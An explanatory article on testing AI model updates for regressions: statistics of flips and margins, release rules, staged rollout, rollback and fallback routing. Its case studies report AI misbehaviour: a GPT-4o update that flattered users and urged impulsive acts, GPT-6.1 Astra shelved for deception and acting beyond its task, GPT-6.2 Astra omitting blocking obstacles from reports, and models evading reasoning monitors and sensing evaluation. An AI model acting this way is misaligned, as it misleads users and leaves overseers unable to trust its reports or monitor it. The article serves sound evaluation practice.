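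The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.6, from 0.3 to 2.9 points. The repair fails if the margin is two points but passes if it is three, even though McNemar's test shows that it probably did some harm. It can pass despite that result because a real loss can still be small enough to accept.

Setting the margin requires a judgement about users that can't be derived from statistics. The developers might accept losing two farewell speeches in 100 if the repair stops most of the abuse, but they shouldn't accept the same margin for replies about medicines. They should also choose the margin before seeing the results, because after measuring an upper limit of 2.9 points they will be inclined to consider a margin of three reasonable.

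A strict margin requires a large test suite. If a repair flips 4.4% of the prompts, as this one did, but has no net effect, the developers would need about 860 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under two percentage points.

### Why the uncertainty is often larger

Testing many groups of prompts separately produces false alarms. If a suite has 20 independent groups and uses a 5% significance level for each, a harmless repair has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, so a group would count as a regression only if its p-value were below 0.0025. A group with 30 negative and 14 positive flips would not meet that threshold. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real damage easier to miss.

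Non-inferiority tests don't need this correction if the repair has to pass in every group. A repair that exceeds the margin in one group has at most a 2.5% chance of passing there by luck, however many other groups there are. But adding groups makes the developers more likely to reject a good repair.

Testing many candidate repairs makes a bad release more likely. If developers try 20 unacceptable repairs on the same final test, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers should therefore reserve one held-out set for the final candidate.

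Related prompts are another source of false confidence. Suppose the 1,000 neighbours are actually 20 paraphrases each of 50 requests. If the repaired model refuses one paraphrase, it will probably refuse others of the same request, so these are not 1,000 independent tests. A common approximation for the effective number is

number of prompts ÷ (1 + (paraphrases per request − 1) × correlation)

If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 95 independent ones. The interval for the loss becomes more than three times as wide, from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 5.8, and the developers can no longer tell whether the repair did any harm. If 1,000 put-down requests with the same structure produced no failures, the developers could rule out only a failure rate above about 3%.

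Repeated replies to a single prompt are related in the same way. Ten replies to each of 100 prompts give a better estimate for those prompts, but they don't replace 1,000 different prompts. Cacioli credits Miller (2024) with introducing model testing to standard errors that account for such clusters. Developers can also estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing requests at random, each with all its paraphrases, and recalculating the loss each time.

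Grader errors also create flips. Suppose every reply from both models is acceptable, but the grader wrongly fails 1% of them at random. On 1,000 prompts, this produces about ten negative and ten positive flips, so such errors could account for almost half of the 44 flips in the example. These random errors add noise without favouring either model. Errors that favour one model are worse. For example, WildGuard missed some refusals, which hid part of the damage from steering.

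A grader that misses failures also weakens a clean result. If it catches only 80% of abusive replies, 1,000 clean tests only rule out a failure rate above about 0.4%, instead of 0.3%. Someone could read both models' replies to the 44 flipped prompts in an hour or two, preferably without knowing which model wrote which. They should also read a random sample of the replies that passed, because a failure the grader missed in both models doesn't show up as a flip.

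### A release rule for the chat model

The developers can combine these tests into a rule, written before they run the final test. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Prompts | Requirement for release |
|---|---|
| The 20 original failing prompts | No abuse in 20 replies to each |
| 1,000 new put-down requests, written separately | No abuse, which supports a limit of about 0.3% |
| 3,000 attempts to extract private data, an earlier fixed failure | No leaks, which supports a limit of about 0.1% |
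| All benign neighbours | Upper end of the interval for the loss below 2 points |
| Each kind of neighbour, such as speeches or complaints | Upper end below 5 points |
| General ability | Upper end below 1 point |
| Long tasks | Upper end below 3 points, and no unauthorised action |

The repair with 30 negative and 14 positive flips would not pass, because the loss on benign neighbours could be as high as 2.9 points. The developers could change the repair and test it on new prompts. They could also test the same repair on more prompts, but only if the rule allowed for a second batch and set a stricter standard to compensate. Adding prompts until the result is good would increase the chance of approving a repair whose loss exceeds the margin.

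The rule has no overall score, so a gain in one row can't make up for a failure in another. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a formal version of this idea. They give each severe type of failure a maximum probability and reject any system that exceeds it. Only among the systems that remain do they compare

value of correct results − cost of computing, retries, human review and minor failures

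The proposal is a conceptual framework without experiments, and its results depend on the limits that people choose. Abbas et al. argue that a company shouldn't set those limits alone, because looser limits make more of its products count as acceptable. They also want each limit to hold for every affected group of users. Otherwise, a repair could pass on average while the model still insulted colleagues with foreign names.

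Rejecting a repair also leaves users with a model that is still abusive, so the developers need a temporary measure, such as a filter that blocks put-down requests. The filter will also block some harmless requests, so it needs its own margin, probably a looser one, and a date by which the developers will replace or review it.

### Rollout, monitoring and rollback

Even a large suite will miss rare failures. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 tests will trigger it. A *staged rollout* gives the repaired model to a small share of users first. If the service handles a million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the repaired model, the fault has a 63% chance of occurring at least once on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

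The developers will learn of a regression after release only if they monitor something that reveals it. They could track refusals, complaints and how often users reword a refused request, and grade a sample of conversations with users' permission. They should compare these numbers with those for users who still have the old model on the same days. If they compared them with last week's numbers instead, they could blame the repair for a change caused by something else, such as a news story about a workplace scandal that doubled the number of requests for put-downs.

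Developers often monitor an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions during long tasks, but this may not detect everything. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitors when testers instructed them to. OpenAI based this finding mainly on adversarial tests. It also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers still have reason to log an agent's actions separately.

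The release rule should also state what will stop the rollout. For example, one confirmed leak of private data could trigger an immediate *rollback*, a return to the previous version, while a rise in refusals could trigger one if it exceeds the margin over two full days. Developers have to keep the old weights, along with the instructions, filters and serving software that went with them, and should rehearse the switch. For the chat model, rolling back restores the abuse, so they have to restore the temporary filter at the same time.

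### Sending risky requests to the old model

If developers could predict which requests a new version would get wrong, they could send only those to the old one. Sheng and Lu looked for measurements that predict negative flips in five updates between successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming problems.

One measurement is the new model's confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its chosen option. Another, *likelihood drift*, compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the new model's answer. If the new model gave each token of its answer a probability of 0.8 and the old model would have given each 0.4, the drift is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 0.69. A large drift means the update made this answer much more likely, so the old model might well have answered differently.

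The best measurement depended on the type of task. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough on simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics, adding likelihood drift or a similar comparison of the two models' probabilities improved the predictions for three of the five updates. Such comparisons helped most often on programming problems, though one of the two programming sets had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update. Combining several comparisons rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

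Low confidence in the old model did not reliably predict negative flips. It predicted them fairly well on one set of multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84, but on the smaller programming set the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Retesting only the prompts on which the old model was unsure would therefore miss many regressions.

Flips are also harder to predict in real use, because nobody knows which requests the old model would get right. On the same multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted flips with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 when the researchers included only questions the old model had answered correctly. The AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when they included all the questions, probably because the new model also tends to have low confidence on questions that both models get wrong, where switching back to the old model wouldn't help.

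Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of problems to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain. The gain was 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems, and they chose the measurement after seeing which one worked. In the other two, the old model corrected some flips but lost about as many of the new model's improvements.

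For the chat model, this kind of fallback has an additional risk, because a put-down request that confuses the repaired model could go back to the old version, which answers it with insults. The developers would have to exclude anything resembling a put-down from fallback and check the old model's replies before users see them. Abbas and colleagues recommend choosing the route by how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. A doubtful request for a farewell speech could go to the old model, while a doubtful request to send a complaint to a manager could wait for a person to approve it. Because the evidence is thin, fallback is worth considering only for a short period after a release, when the developers are keeping the old model available anyway.

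### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Three decisions by OpenAI show how one developer has dealt with regressions in widely used models. All three involve new versions of whole models, but a targeted repair raises the same questions.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

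The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The separate tests had not revealed this combined effect, which is a good reason to rerun the whole suite on the exact version that developers plan to release.

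Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but the suite used for release decisions had no test for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

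A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. More users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the replies, but people often like flattery. The new training reward also came from users' ratings, so the training and the test were open to the same bias. If the chat model's developers train a repair against one grader, they should use a different grader, or people, to decide whether to release it.

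The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Users spent several days with the faulty model even though the old one was available. Because the rollout reached everyone within two days, OpenAI had little time to notice the problem while it affected only a few users.

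OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its deception and hallucination tests mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

A tester's impression doesn't fit easily into a rule with numerical limits, but the chat model's developers could agree on a procedure for handling it. If any two experienced testers raise a concern, the release would pause until someone has written a test for it and run that test on both versions.

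### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

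By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Greater skill at working alone makes this kind of failure more dangerous, since nobody is there to notice when the model exceeds its task or misreports what it did. An average of capability and safety scores might have supported release despite this danger.

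The decision to release the next version was less clear-cut. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model called Sol in November 2026 despite knowing of a regression. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, covers this problem in a section on "blocker deception".

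OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Like the learned prefix that Arif and colleagues put before a user's input, the instructions change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. They are quick to add and easy to withdraw, but they protect only the products that include them. A company that builds its own agent on the same model would have to write and test similar instructions.

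Publishing the regression at least lets such companies look for it. The regression can also hide others. Suppose an agent can't open a folder of emails and writes its complaint to the manager without them. If the agent doesn't mention the folder it couldn't open, a grader that reads only the finished complaint may pass it, and the developers will miss a negative flip.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes the system card's findings that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make it harder to know whether the added instructions work as well in real use as in tests. The most direct check would be to compare a sample of Codex's reports with its logs, which record each file it failed to open.
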